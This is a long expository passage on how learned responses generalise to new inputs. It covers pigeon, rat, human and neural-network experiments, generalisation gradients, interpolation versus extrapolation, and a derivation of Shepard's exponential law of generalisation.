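# How learned behaviour generalises to inputs outside its training: tests in animals and artificial learners

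## What a generalisation test measures

Generalisation occurs when a learner gives a learned response, at full strength or only weakly, to inputs it never met in training. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, recounts an early example from Ivan Pavlov's work, in which a dog that got food after a luminous circle but not after a luminous square at first salivated to both. Researchers have since run versions of the same experiment on pigeons, rats, human volunteers, programs that label photographs and chatbots. They train the learner on some inputs, present others, and record what it does.

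In a simple generalisation test, the experimenter lights a small disc with pure green light, at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and occasionally gives a pigeon food for pecking at it. The experimenter then stops the food and lights the disc in other colours, including a slightly yellower green of 560 nanometres. Blough uses this example in *Experimental Measurement and Computation of Similarity*. It comes from a 1956 experiment by Guttman and Kalish.

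This bird's experiment illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The 550-nanometre light is the training stimulus, also called the S+ because pecking at it brought food. Each light in the later series is a test stimulus. If the experimenter had sometimes lit the disc in another colour during training and never given food for pecking at it, that colour would be an S−, and training with both would be discrimination training. A plot of pecks against wavelength is called a generalisation gradient, and it usually peaks at the trained colour and falls on either side. The slopes are steep if the bird pecked mainly at colours close to the trained one, and the line is flat if it pecked at all of them about equally.

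In an extinction test, no response earns food. Experimenters withhold food because a pigeon rewarded for pecking at 560 nanometres would learn about that wavelength, and after a few trials its pecks there would reflect the new learning instead of its original training. An unrewarded bird gradually stops pecking altogether, so the test has to be short.

### The training distribution and what lies outside it

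For a learner trained on a single light, every other input is new. Many learners in later experiments train on thousands or millions of different inputs, and most of those learners are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes a result to the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the final output closer to the desired one. The numbers the units produce for a given input are called the network's activations.

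A learner's training distribution is the source of its training inputs, including how often each kind of input appears. A test input from the same source is in-distribution, even if that exact input never appeared in training. An input from a different source is out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift. A change in frequency alone can be a shift. For example, a collection of pictures with nine cats for every dog has a different distribution from one with nine dogs for every cat, although both contain the same kinds of picture.

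An input can also be new because it combines familiar features in a way that never appeared in training. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, give an example with shape and size. Suppose the training pictures contain only small hearts and large squares, and the test picture is a small square. A network that told hearts from squares purely by size would make no mistakes in training but would label the small square a heart. Real training sets always lack some combinations, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

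### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means responding to a value between trained values, and extrapolation means responding to one beyond them. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested both on diffusion models, neural networks that generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained models to draw circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, so a request for a radius of 12.5 tests interpolation and one for 25 tests extrapolation. The models drew 96.8% of the in-between sizes correctly, but 51.5% of the sizes outside the range. Above the range, every model succeeded up to a radius of 24 and failed from 27 on.

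People show a similar drop, though probably a smaller one. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review experiments in which people learn how one quantity depends on another, such as how the severity of symptoms depends on the dose of a poison. Participants' predictions are highly accurate between the trained doses and still well above chance beyond them. The networks that Schott and colleagues trained to estimate properties such as size from a picture tended to give a value inside the trained range when the true value was outside it.

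With several variables, a test input usually counts as "between" the training inputs if it lies inside their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For two variables, the hull is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins that mark the training inputs on a board. In the example of hearts and squares, the pins sit at two opposite corners, so the band collapses to the diagonal between them. The small square sits at an empty corner, outside the hull, though it is within the training range of both variables.

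This definition gives odd results when there are many variables. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about N training points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull goes to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, each picture consists of 150,528 numbers, and the training set has about a million pictures. So practically every new photograph lies outside the hull, including those from the same collection, which networks still label well.

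Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data does not predict how well a network will perform on it. That seems right for raw pixels. It does not conflict with the circle experiment, where the experimenters chose one variable, radius, and knew exactly which values the models had trained on. The word "extrapolation" is useful when it refers to a few named variables, because otherwise it applies to nearly every input, including in-distribution ones.

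### Which way the new input differs

Anyone who builds a generalisation test has to choose how the new inputs will differ from the training inputs, how to measure that difference, and what behaviour to count as the response. Each of these choices can change the result.

Take the rats that Karl Lashley trained in the 1930s, which Zoccolan (2015), in *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*, describes. A rat on a stand had to jump at one of two cards bearing different shapes, say a triangle and a circle. The correct card fell back and let the rat through to food. The wrong one was rigid, and the rat dropped into a net. Rats that had learned a pair of shapes still chose correctly when Lashley changed the size of the shapes or broke up their outlines, but they coped much less well when he rotated them. A test with size changes alone would have made the rats look like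 good generalisers, and a test with rotations alone would have made them look like poor ones. (Lashley used few rats per condition and few trials per rat, as Zoccolan points out, so the details deserve some caution.)

Networks generalise unevenly too. Sethi and colleagues also trained models on pictures of two to seven circles and asked for zero, one, eight or nine. They trained other models on arrows at some angles and asked for the remaining angles. When they replaced their standard network design with another of about the same size, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 79.6% on the untrained counts but fell from 68.0% to 11.2% on the untrained angles. The standard design's scores varied a lot between training runs, so the gain in counting is less certain than it looks. Still, it would be hard to say from these results which design generalises better without naming the kind of new input.

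### How to measure the difference

Physical units such as nanometres, pixels and degrees are the easiest scale to use, but they are a poor guide to what the learner treats as similar. Blough points out that the pigeons trained with light at 550 nanometres pecked more at 560 than at 540, although both are 10 nanometres away. Thalmann and Schulz note that people generalise more readily between tones an octave apart, even though one has twice the frequency of the other.

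Another way is to build the scale from the learner's own confusions. In a 1972 experiment that Blough describes, Schneider showed pigeons two lights side by side. A peck to the right earned food if the wavelengths matched, and a peck to the left earned food if they differed. A computer program then arranged the lights on a map so that, as nearly as possible, pairs the birds confused more often were closer together. Psychologists call such a map a psychological space. Schneider's eleven wavelengths formed a colour circle much like the human one.

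With enough items, the order of the errors by size is sufficient, and their actual sizes aren't needed. Blough demonstrates this by taking the airline distances between 15 or more American cities and distorting them in a way that keeps their order, such as squaring them. The program still puts the cities in their proper places.

The method needs a lot of data, since the 26 letters of the alphabet alone make 325 pairs. It also usually assumes that all learners share one map, but Yu, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023), in *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, object that people differ a good deal in how they perceive the same stimulus. Relying on the experimenter's own perception is worse, though. Weisman and Spetch, in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects*, warn that birds and mammals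 have such different visual systems that nobody can assume birds see pictures as people do.

Researchers can read out every activation in a neural network, which gives them a scale for comparing inputs that they don't have with animals. Each input produces a list of activations, and the distance between two lists is the representational distance. It is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on which activations are included. Balestriero and colleagues fed photographs to a network already trained on ImageNet, took the 512 activations it produced for each one, and checked how many test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 10 randomly chosen activations, 90% did, but this fell to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30. They also found that common methods for flattening such data into a two-dimensional plot make outlying points look as if they lie among the others.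 Researchers therefore need to check distances in activations against the network's behaviour, just as they need to check distances in nanometres against the pigeon's.

### What counts as a response

A response can be a number of pecks, a drop of saliva, a delay, a choice between two cards, a rating on a scale, a label or a paragraph of text. Two measures of the same animal can lead to different conclusions about how far its learning generalised. *How to stay perfect*, a study of memory in squirrels, took animals that already knew how to open one puzzle box and gave them a different box with a similar problem. On the first trial they took a median of 23 seconds to approach it, against 11 seconds for the old box, so by this measure they treated it as new. By solving time, though, they carried over nearly everything they had learned. They needed about 2 seconds for each success, against 1 second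 before, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Scoring rules matter just as much with machines. Sethi and colleagues counted a circle as correct only if the area it shared with the ideal circle was at least 90% of the area the two covered together. For circles with the same centre, that allows an error of about 5% in the radius. Under this rule, the models failed completely a few pixels beyond the trained range. Yet at every size outside that range except a radius of 1, the circles they drew matched the request better than a circle of the nearest trained size would have. The models adjusted in the right direction but not by enough, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show.

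### When the learner does not respond

If the pigeon ignores the yellower light, it may have noticed the change and held back for that reason, even though what it had learned would still apply. Something like this probably happened in *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees (Poecile atricapillus)*. The birds had learned to tell sequences of identical sounds from sequences of different ones. Each bird's highest response rate was between 66% and 93% for new sequences of familiar sounds, but between 25% and 44% for sequences of sounds it had never heard. The birds still generally responded more to "different" than to "same" among the unfamiliar sounds, so the distinction had carried over. The experimenters could see this because they compared the two kinds of unfamiliar sequence with each other rather than with the training sounds.

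The other explanation is that the learner never picked up the feature the experimenter had in mind. When Lashley covered parts of his figures, he found that most of the rats were reacting to only a piece of them, often the lower edge. If a test altered that edge but kept the triangle recognisable to a human, the rats would fail it. The failure would be very weak evidence about whether rats can generalise from one triangle to another, because these rats had not learned "triangle".

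A strong response to a new stimulus can also have several explanations. In a typical fear experiment, people see a circle of one size before a painful electric shock and then see circles of other sizes. Yu and colleagues argue that someone who expects a shock after all of them may be generalising broadly, may be unable to tell the sizes apart, or may never have learned which circle came with the shock. The gradient is flat in all three cases. To separate perception and learning from generalisation, Yu and colleagues used data from experiments in which participants estimated the circle's size on every trial as well as rating how much they expected a shock. In earlier work that they cite, gradients became much narrower once researchers had accounted for errors of perception. Many older gradients were measured without such a check, so they may overstate how far the learning itself spread.

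### Animals and models as subjects

Experimenters know only part of what an animal experienced before it reached the laboratory, but researchers can often list every picture used to train an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to pictures. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, trains on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and outsiders can rarely tell whether that text included a supposedly new question. Human volunteers pose much the same problem, which is why psychologists, as Thalmann and Schulz note, like to test them on artificial objects that nobody has encountered before.

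A trained network is a file, so researchers can copy it, test one copy without changing its weights, and fine-tune another, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. They can also repeat the whole training with the same data and different random numbers, whereas they can't repeat an animal's upbringing. Sethi and colleagues repeated the training ten times with the arrows, using every angle from 45 to 315 degrees, and tested the models on the remaining angles. All ten models were accurate on the trained angles. On the untrained ones, four had average errors below 2 degrees, three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three had errors above 30 degrees, so a single training run could have landed in any of these groups. Researchers often have only one run of the largest language models because each run is very expensive.

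## Training on one stimulus and testing a graded series

The simplest kind of generalisation test uses one training stimulus and a series of test stimuli that differ from it in steps along a single dimension, such as colour, pitch or size. Lagan (1962), in *Subjective pitch and the generalization gradient*, quotes Pavlov's early report of the usual result: once a tone of 1,000 cycles per second made a dog salivate, other tones did too, but less so the further they were from the original. Touches on the skin followed the same pattern.

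Researchers could not reliably measure that decline until the middle of the century. An animal that has been fed after every response tends to stop responding soon after the food ends, often before the experimenter can test the whole series. Shepard (1987) credits the advance to Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish, who in 1956 used the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of rewarding responses only occasionally.

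### Guttman and Kalish's pigeons

Guttman and Kalish trained the 550-nanometre pigeons described earlier alongside other groups at 530, 580 and 600 nanometres, a range that people see as green to orange. All the birds pecked at a lit disc, called a key, to earn food on a variable-interval schedule. After each reward, an unpredictable time had to pass before a peck would earn the next one. Pigeons peck at a moderate, steady rate on such a schedule, and they keep pecking for a long time after the food stops. *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension* (Crowley, 1977) says that Guttman and Kalish exploited this persistence. It gave them enough pecks at each test wavelength to draw a gradient for a single bird.

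In the unrewarded test, the birds saw the series of wavelengths repeatedly, in random order. The random order matters because the birds gradually responded less as the test went on. If the trained colour had always come first and the most different colour last, this decline alone would have made responses fall with distance from the trained colour.

In each group, the gradient peaked at the trained wavelength. Textbooks usually draw it as a symmetrical tent or bell, although the gradient for the birds trained at 550 nanometres was skewed towards 560. Other experimenters soon took up the method. *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)* (Honig and Urcuioli, 1981) is a 41-page selective review of the next 25 years of research. Crowley lists gradients for the angle of a line, brightness, the tilt of a cage floor and the flow of air, and similar curves from rats, monkeys, goldfish and people.

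### Did the birds confuse the colours?

In *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization*, Guttman and Kalish tested whether animals generalise between stimuli because they can't tell them apart. A pigeon trained at 550 nanometres, for example, might peck at 560 only because it can't distinguish the two. If so, gradients should be wider in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons are worse at telling neighbouring wavelengths apart. To check this, the experimenters needed to train groups at several wavelengths and compare their gradients.

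Guttman and Kalish found no relation between how well pigeons discriminate wavelengths and the shape of their gradients, according to the abstract of a 1961 paper by Blough, reproduced on the Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts. If the birds had been responding to every colour they mistook for the trained one, the shape of the gradients should have been related to how well they discriminated.

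Later data suggest that the "no relation" claim is too strong. In *Color-naming functions for the pigeon*, Wright and Cumming (1971) trained six pigeons to look at a colour on a centre key and choose the matching colour from two side keys. They occasionally put an untrained wavelength in the centre and recorded which trained colour the bird chose. The wavelength at which a bird's choices switch from one trained colour to another marks a boundary between two hues as the bird sees them. Goldman, Lanson and Rivera compare these boundaries with gradients from other pigeons. Every bird's responding dropped rapidly at 540 nanometres, in agreement with Wright and Cumming, and two of the four birds' responding also dropped steeply at 590. Goldman and colleagues also cite a 1983 summary by Emmerton, who found that results from gradients, matching and direct discrimination tests corresponded closely.

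So a pigeon's ability to tell stimuli apart does affect where its gradient is steep, and Guttman and Kalish may have missed this because they compared fairly coarse gradients with older measurements of pigeon vision. But confusion can't fully explain why animals respond to untrained stimuli, because they often respond to ones they could easily learn to tell from the trained one, as pigeons trained with a tone clearly show.

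### Pigeons that ignored the pitch of a tone

Jenkins and Harrison trained pigeons to peck a lit key for food while a 1,000-hertz tone was sounding. For one group, the tone came on whenever the lights in the box did. During training, these birds never heard another tone and never had a chance to peck when food was unavailable. Jenkins and Harrison then tested them with tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz, more than three octaves. According to the textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization*, the birds pecked about equally during all of them.

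Another group of pigeons earned food during the 1,000-hertz tone and nothing during a 950-hertz tone, and their gradient was tent-shaped. The tone-only group could presumably hear the difference between 300 and 1,000 hertz just as well, but their gradient was flat because they had not learned that pitch mattered.

In an experiment published in 1960, Jenkins and Harrison also tried silence as the contrast. The birds earned food only when the 1,000-hertz tone was on. The gradient again peaked near 1,000 hertz, although these birds had never heard a second pitch before the test. This result is hard to fit into either of the two theories psychologists were then debating.

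Clark Hull proposed that when an animal learns to respond to a stimulus, the habit extends to physically similar stimuli, and more weakly the less similar they are. In his theory this spread is innate, so the animal doesn't need to learn anything about the differences. Training on one stimulus should therefore be enough to produce a peaked gradient.

Lashley and Wade, by contrast, argued that an animal that has never compared different colours or pitches treats them all as equivalent, so its gradient should be flat. They held that a peak appears only as the animal learns to tell the values apart, and that the curve gets steeper as it learns to do so more accurately.

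Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, trained on one colour, produced peaked gradients, as Hull would expect. Jenkins and Harrison's tone-only birds, trained on one pitch, produced flat ones, as Lashley and Wade would expect. For the group trained to distinguish the tone from silence, Hull's theory doesn't explain why periods of silence should make such a difference to responses to other pitches, and Lashley and Wade's doesn't explain how the birds could learn about pitch when they heard only one in training.

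More training on a single stimulus can also sharpen a gradient. *Attention & Categorization* describes an experiment in which Hearst and Koresko trained four groups of pigeons to peck at a disc with a vertical line on it, for 2, 4, 7 or 14 sessions of 50 minutes, and then tested them with the line at nine orientations. Birds with two sessions pecked about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one, while birds with fourteen sessions pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line as at the horizontal one. None of the birds had trained with a second orientation. Lashley and Wade could reply that pigeons see edges at many angles in daily life, and everyday experience is also the obvious objection to Guttman and Kalish.

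The flat gradients with tones may have another cause. When later experimenters repeated Jenkins and Harrison's procedure, they again found that the tone had little control over pecking, but they traced this to the light on the key. The pigeons pecked at the lit key while the tone played in the background, and the light seems to have kept them from learning much about the tone, an effect psychologists call overshadowing. If this explanation is right, the difference between Jenkins and Harrison's results and Guttman and Kalish's depends more on what the birds were attending to than on whether they had compared stimuli. Guttman and Kalish's pigeons pecked at the coloured spot itself. Training against silence would steepen the gradient because it makes the tone the only useful sign of food, so the bird has to listen to the tone and learns something about its pitch.

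### Birds raised in light of one colour

Adult pigeons have seen many colours before they reach the laboratory, so Guttman and Kalish's birds might already have learned to tell colours apart. Several experimenters tried to rule this out by using sodium lamps or filters to raise birds from hatching in light of nearly a single wavelength.

In the early 1960s, Peterson raised ducklings in light of 589 nanometres. *Attention & Categorization* reports that their gradients were relatively flat, while ducklings raised in ordinary light had steep ones, which favours Lashley and Wade. Riley and Leuin raised young birds in the same wavelength, trained them ten days after hatching to peck at a disc of that colour, and tested them a week later at 569 and 550 nanometres. The birds pecked more at 569, the colour nearer the trained one, which favours Hull.

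The two results conflict less than they seem to. Peterson tested a much wider range of colours, and *Attention & Categorization* points out that his ducklings' responding may have dropped a little at the colours Riley and Leuin used. A shallow gradient can look flat when compared with a very steep one. Riley and Leuin used only two test colours, enough to show that the birds preferred the nearer one but not to show the shape of a gradient.

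Other attempts also gave mixed results. Ganz and Riesen (1962), Malott (1968), and Rudolph and Honig (1972) all found peaked gradients in young animals without the relevant experience. But Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel found flat gradients in birds they had raised hearing only one sound.

In a 1975 experiment, whose abstract the Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, ducklings were raised in either 589-nanometre light or white light. The experimenters then rewarded them for responding at 589 and withheld reward at 570 for some birds and at 610 for others. Birds trained against 570 responded most at 600, and birds trained against 610 responded most at 580. This shift away from the unrewarded stimulus (the S−) is called peak shift. The peaks were in the same places whichever light the birds were raised in. A duckling raised in 589-nanometre light and trained against 570 had never seen a wavelength above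 589, yet it responded to 600 as if it lay on the opposite side of 589 from 570. The experimenters concluded that ducklings have an innate basis for ordering colours.

That conclusion seems right, but an innate order doesn't guarantee a steep gradient. Training with two colours had given these ducklings reason to attend to colour before the test. The rearing experiments make it unlikely that birds have to learn which colours are similar. But experience affects how steeply responding falls as colours become less similar, and its effect seems stronger for sound. Hull was therefore wrong to treat the gradient as an automatic result of training, and Lashley and Wade were wrong to claim that an inexperienced animal must treat all values alike.

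### Conditioned fear in people

Hull relied heavily on a 1937 experiment in which Carl Hovland gave 20 volunteers a mild electric shock to the wrist together with a tone. After 16 pairings, the tone alone made them sweat slightly, which Hovland measured as a change in the skin's electrical resistance. He used four tones, from about 150 to about 1,970 cycles per second, each 25 just noticeable differences from the next. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change in pitch that a listener can detect. Half the volunteers trained on the highest tone and half on the lowest, so that a general tendency to react more to high or low tones would cancel out.

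The average response fell from about 18 millimetres of pen movement at the trained tone to 14.9 at the next tone, 13.6 at the one after and just under 13 at the furthest. It fell steeply at first and then more slowly, and Hull built that shape into his equation for generalisation. The furthest tone was 75 just noticeable differences from the trained one and still produced roughly two-thirds of the full response. People can easily tell tones that far apart from each other, so this result is evidence against the idea that generalisation is just confusion between stimuli.

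Attempts to reproduce Hovland's curve have had mixed results. Lagan describes a repetition by Littman in the late 1940s in which all 22 people showed conditioning and generalisation, but the gradient was almost flat. Lagan's own experiment, also with 22 people, used tones spaced in mels, a scale based on how high listeners judge a tone to be. It produced a curve much like Hovland's, and the individual gradients followed the same pattern as the average. Skin responses are an imprecise measure of generalisation, because someone who has just had several shocks may sweat a little at any sound. That would raise responses to the tones furthest from the training tone without any learning about the tones.

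Most modern versions use circles or rings of graded size, as in the fear experiments described earlier, and much of the interest in them is clinical. A person bitten by one dog may reasonably be wary of others, but fearing every harmless dog is a handicap. Yu and colleagues cite research that associates excessive generalisation with anxiety disorders, autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A person who generalises excessively would have a flatter gradient, with a strong response to sizes that never came with a shock.

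Fear ratings alone can't show that fear itself generalises more widely in anxious people, because a difference between patients and healthy volunteers could also come from the failures of perception or learning that Yu and colleagues warn about.

Tests that vary size are also harder to interpret because subjects may respond more to larger stimuli regardless of their training, which is less of a problem with colour. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, experimenters trained rats to approach a panel of one length, then measured how much time the rats spent near panels of other lengths. The rats responded more to longer panels than to shorter ones. They spent more time near a panel twice as long as the trained one than near the trained panel itself, although nobody had trained them to avoid short panels. Something similar may have happened in a fear experiment that Grant and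 colleagues ran with people in the early 1950s. They paired a shock with a rectangle 12 inches tall and tested rectangles from 9 to 15 inches. Responses weakened on both sides of 12 inches but rose again at 15. If people also tend to respond more to bigger things, the gradient will differ depending on whether the largest ring in an experiment is always the most dangerous or always the safest.

### Testing the same learner repeatedly

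Guttman and Kalish showed every test colour to every bird. This within-subject design needs few animals and gives a complete gradient for each, but a bird's response to one colour may depend on the colours it has just seen. In a between-subject design, each animal or group gets only one test stimulus. Grant and colleagues used this design for their rectangles and looked at the first test trial, before anyone had learned that the shocks were over. However, a between-subject gradient doesn't describe any individual, and chance differences between groups can put bumps in it, which might explain the reversal at 15 inches.

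Between-subject tests also produce gradients, so the gradients in within-subject tests are probably not just products of repeated testing. In *Generalization Gradients for Acquisition and Extinction in Human Contingency Learning*, people learned that one stimulus predicted an outcome. Each of five groups then received a test stimulus with a different degree of similarity to the trained one, and responding varied with similarity.

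The same experiment also shows how unrewarded tests can change the responding they are meant to measure. After the test, the experimenters presented each group's new stimulus without the outcome until people stopped responding to it, then brought back the original stimulus. How far responding recovered depended on the group, so learning that the new stimulus no longer predicted the outcome had carried over to the original. In a pigeon test, each unrewarded presentation of 560 nanometres would likewise reduce pecking at 550 and 570 to some degree. A second experiment suggested that this unlearning spreads somewhat less widely than the original learning.

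Responses can also drift during a test for reasons unrelated to reward. An abstract reproduced by the Behaviorist Book Club describes people who saw a light of 550 nanometres and then judged a series of others. Their gradients peaked at 540, but when the experimenters examined the test stage by stage, they found that the peak had started at 550 and moved gradually towards purer greens. A reader who saw only the final average would conclude that the volunteers had misremembered the colour from the start.

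Some experimenters avoid extinction by mixing occasional unrewarded test stimuli into ordinary rewarded training. The animal keeps responding, so they can collect data for weeks. But the animal gets food only at the trained stimulus, which is discrimination training, so the test itself may make the gradient steeper.

*Attention & Categorization* describes experiments by Thomas and colleagues, who generally found wider gradients when they left more time between training and testing. In some of these experiments, the animals still responded as much to the trained stimulus but responded more to the new ones, as if they had forgotten exactly what the trained one looked like. Two laboratories that use identical training can therefore get different gradients if they test after different delays.

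### Choosing the test stimuli and the scale

The range and spacing of the test stimuli limit what a gradient can reveal. Peterson's findings disagreed with Riley and Leuin's partly because of the ranges they chose. Stevenson (1966, *Stimulus generalization*) trained pigeons with an S+ of 550 nanometres and an S−, then tested some of them at wavelengths near the S+. These birds responded most at 538 and 544 nanometres. With wider spacing, such as tests only at 530, 550 and 570, she could easily have put the peak at 550 and missed the displacement.

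Changing the wavelength can also change how bright a light looks to the animal. Goldman and colleagues discuss goldfish that Yarczower and Bitterman trained at single wavelengths without controlling for brightness. Fish trained at 550 nanometres had an almost symmetrical gradient, but fish trained at 580 responded most at 560. The peak at 560 may reflect how goldfish see colour, or that light may have looked brighter to them.

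Researchers must also decide whether to compare absolute or relative rates. Suppose one pigeon pecks 100 times a minute at the trained colour and 50 times at a test colour, while another pecks 40 and 20 times. The first pigeon's gradient is steeper in absolute terms, with a drop of 50 pecks a minute against 20, but the relative gradients are identical because both pigeons pecked half as often at the test colour. The better measure depends on why the second pigeon is slower. If it is just less hungry, relative rates make the fairer comparison.

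The choice between absolute and relative measures can change a conclusion, though it doesn't always. According to *Attention & Categorization*, animals that get food more often during training tend to have steeper gradients. In *Effects of variable-interval value and amount of training on stimulus generalization*, Walker and Branch trained three groups of pigeons for ten sessions with a 501-nanometre light, giving them food every 30, 120 or 240 seconds on average. The groups' gradients had similar shapes on both measures. An eightfold difference in the time between rewards therefore had little effect on how these birds generalised across colours, so the rule may hold only under some conditions.

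### Smooth curves from abrupt behaviour

Averaging across animals can produce a smooth curve even when no individual animal's curve is smooth. If ten pigeons each pecked at full speed up to some wavelength and not at all beyond it, with a different cut-off for each bird, their average would fall gradually and match none of them. Guttman and Kalish could address this problem by plotting birds individually, but a single bird's rate is also an average, taken over all the seconds for which a colour was on.

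Crowley describes how Blough timed the gaps between individual pecks in 1963. When a pigeon pecked less often at a new colour, most of the gaps stayed about the same length, but a few very long ones appeared. The lower average rate came mostly from these long pauses, when the bird did something else, rather than from slower pecking.

Migler (1964), in *Effects of averaging data during stimulus generalization*, found the same thing in an experiment designed to reveal such mixtures. Two rats learned to press one key and then another. When a clicker ran at 2.5 clicks per second, they had to wait at least six seconds between the presses. At 45.8 clicks per second, they could press the second key immediately. After 45 sessions, the rats had two clearly separate habits. Migler then made every tenth trial a test at one of six intermediate click rates.

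On almost every trial, the rats either pressed quickly or waited about six seconds, and the click rate changed only how often they did each. The median delay still changed roughly smoothly with the click rate, so a graph of the medians looks like an ordinary gradient. Migler concluded that the slope came entirely from averaging two different behaviours. He tested only two rats, but the pattern appeared in both and held up when he repeated each test.

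Migler's rats had learned only two delays, so perhaps they had no intermediate response available. Wildemann and Holland, whose 1972 experiment Crowley also describes, gave pigeons a response that could vary continuously. The birds pecked at a featureless strip divided into five invisible zones, and each zone had its own tone, in order of pitch. When birds trained only with tones 2 and 4 heard tone 3, they divided their pecks about equally between zones 2 and 4, where pecking had earned them food, although they could easily have pecked in zone 3. Birds trained with tones 1, 3 and 5 likewise pecked mostly in the two nearest trained zones when they heard an in-between tone.

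All the animals in the last two experiments had learned more than one response, so the results don't necessarily apply to a pigeon trained on a single colour. But Blough's timings come from the single-key procedure, and they support the same interpretation. When a bird responds at a middling rate on a generalisation gradient, it is probably switching between pecking as it learned to and not pecking at all, rather than pecking steadily but more slowly. It probably spends less time pecking as the colour gets further from the one it was trained on.

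## Theories of how responding falls with distance

Generalisation gradients come in many shapes when plotted against nanometres, cycles per second or degrees, even within one species. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that they share one shape when plotted against distance in psychological space. Under his universal law of generalisation, the probability that a learned response extends to a new stimulus falls exponentially with that distance, so each further unit multiplies the probability by the same fraction. If a stimulus one unit from the trained one gets half the full response, a stimulus at two units gets a quarter and one at three units gets an eighth. Shepard meant the law to cover every intelligent organism, because he derived it from how such an organism ought to generalise.

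### Deriving the curve from one encounter

An animal that eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill has direct evidence about only that berry, but other berries of the same kind are probably poisonous too, even if they are a little larger or darker. Shepard represents the kind as a region of the animal's psychological space, called the consequential region because everything in it has the same consequence. The animal knows that the region includes the berry it ate but not how far it extends in any direction, so it has to estimate the chance that the next berry is inside.

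Shepard also assumes that the region is in one piece, with no harmless berries in a gap between poisonous ones. He argues in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (2001) that natural selection would favour animals born with this assumption over those that had to learn it by "trial and possibly fatal error".

With a single dimension, such as size, the region is a stretch of a line, and the trained stimulus is equally likely to be anywhere along it. If the stretch has length s and a new stimulus is at distance d from the trained one, the stretch includes the new stimulus with probability 1 − d/s when d is less than s, and with probability 0 otherwise. For a new stimulus 10 units away, this probability is 0.75 if the region is 40 units long and 0.17 if it is 12 units long.

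Since the animal doesn't know the region's length, s, it has to average over the possible lengths. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, recommend the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible. If the animal assumes only an average length, 1/μ, this is the density μ·exp(−μs), where exp means e raised to the power in brackets. A region's chance of including the stimulus the animal meets is proportional to its length, so after the encounter the density is μ²s·exp(−μs), with an average length of 2/μ.

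The probability that the new stimulus has the same consequence is then the integral, over all lengths s greater than d, of

(1 − d/s) · μ²s·exp(−μs) = μ²(s − d)·exp(−μs).

Substituting t = s − d gives μ²·exp(−μd) times the integral of t·exp(−μt) from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1/μ², so the result is exactly exp(−μd).

If μ is 0.1 per unit, the region's average length after the encounter is 20 units. The predicted response is 0.37 of its full strength at a distance of 10 units, 0.14 at 20 and 0.05 at 30.

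Shepard and Kannappan say that the result depends remarkably little on the assumed region sizes, and that any reasonable choice gives a roughly exponential curve. The table shows the same calculation for four probability densities of region length, each taken as the density after the encounter.

| Assumed region lengths | Response at 10 units | At 20 units | At 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density μ²s·exp(−μs), with μ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
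| All lengths up to 40 equally likely | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Every region exactly 20 long | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| No region shorter than 10, density 10/s² above that | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The responses in the first two rows are nearly the same at 10 and 20 units, although the densities look quite different. If an animal knew the region's exact length, its gradient would be a straight line, as in the third row. In the fourth row, very long regions are fairly common, and the response only halves each time the distance doubles. "Reasonable" therefore has to exclude quite a lot of densities, including those in the last two rows.

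If p(s) is the density of lengths, the slope of the gradient at distance d changes at the rate p(d)/d, which can't be negative. All of these curves therefore fall at least as steeply next to the trained stimulus as anywhere further out, and no choice of lengths can produce a bell with a rounded top.

With two dimensions, the result also depends on how the region's extents along them are related. Suppose a berry differs from the poisonous one by 3 units in size and 4 in darkness. If the two extents are independent, the probabilities for size and darkness multiply, and exp(−0.3) times exp(−0.4) gives 0.50. This is equivalent to adding the differences to get a city-block distance of 7. If regions that are wide in one dimension tend to be wide in the other, the straight-line distance of 5 fits better and gives a response of 0.61.

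### Is the law circular?

Researchers usually estimate psychological distances from the learner's own responses, as Schneider did with pigeons to map colours. If they place two stimuli far apart because animals rarely generalise between them, it is circular to conclude that animals rarely generalise between distant stimuli.

Shepard's procedure starts with the probability of giving one stimulus the response learned for another. Suppose the response learned for A is given to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.4, and the response learned for B is given to B with probability 0.5 and to A with probability 0.25. Shepard multiplied the two cross-probabilities (0.4 × 0.25), divided by the product of the other two (0.8 × 0.5), and took the square root, which gives 0.5 here. This calculation evens out a general preference for one of the responses. A scaling program then turns the values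 for all pairs of stimuli into a map.

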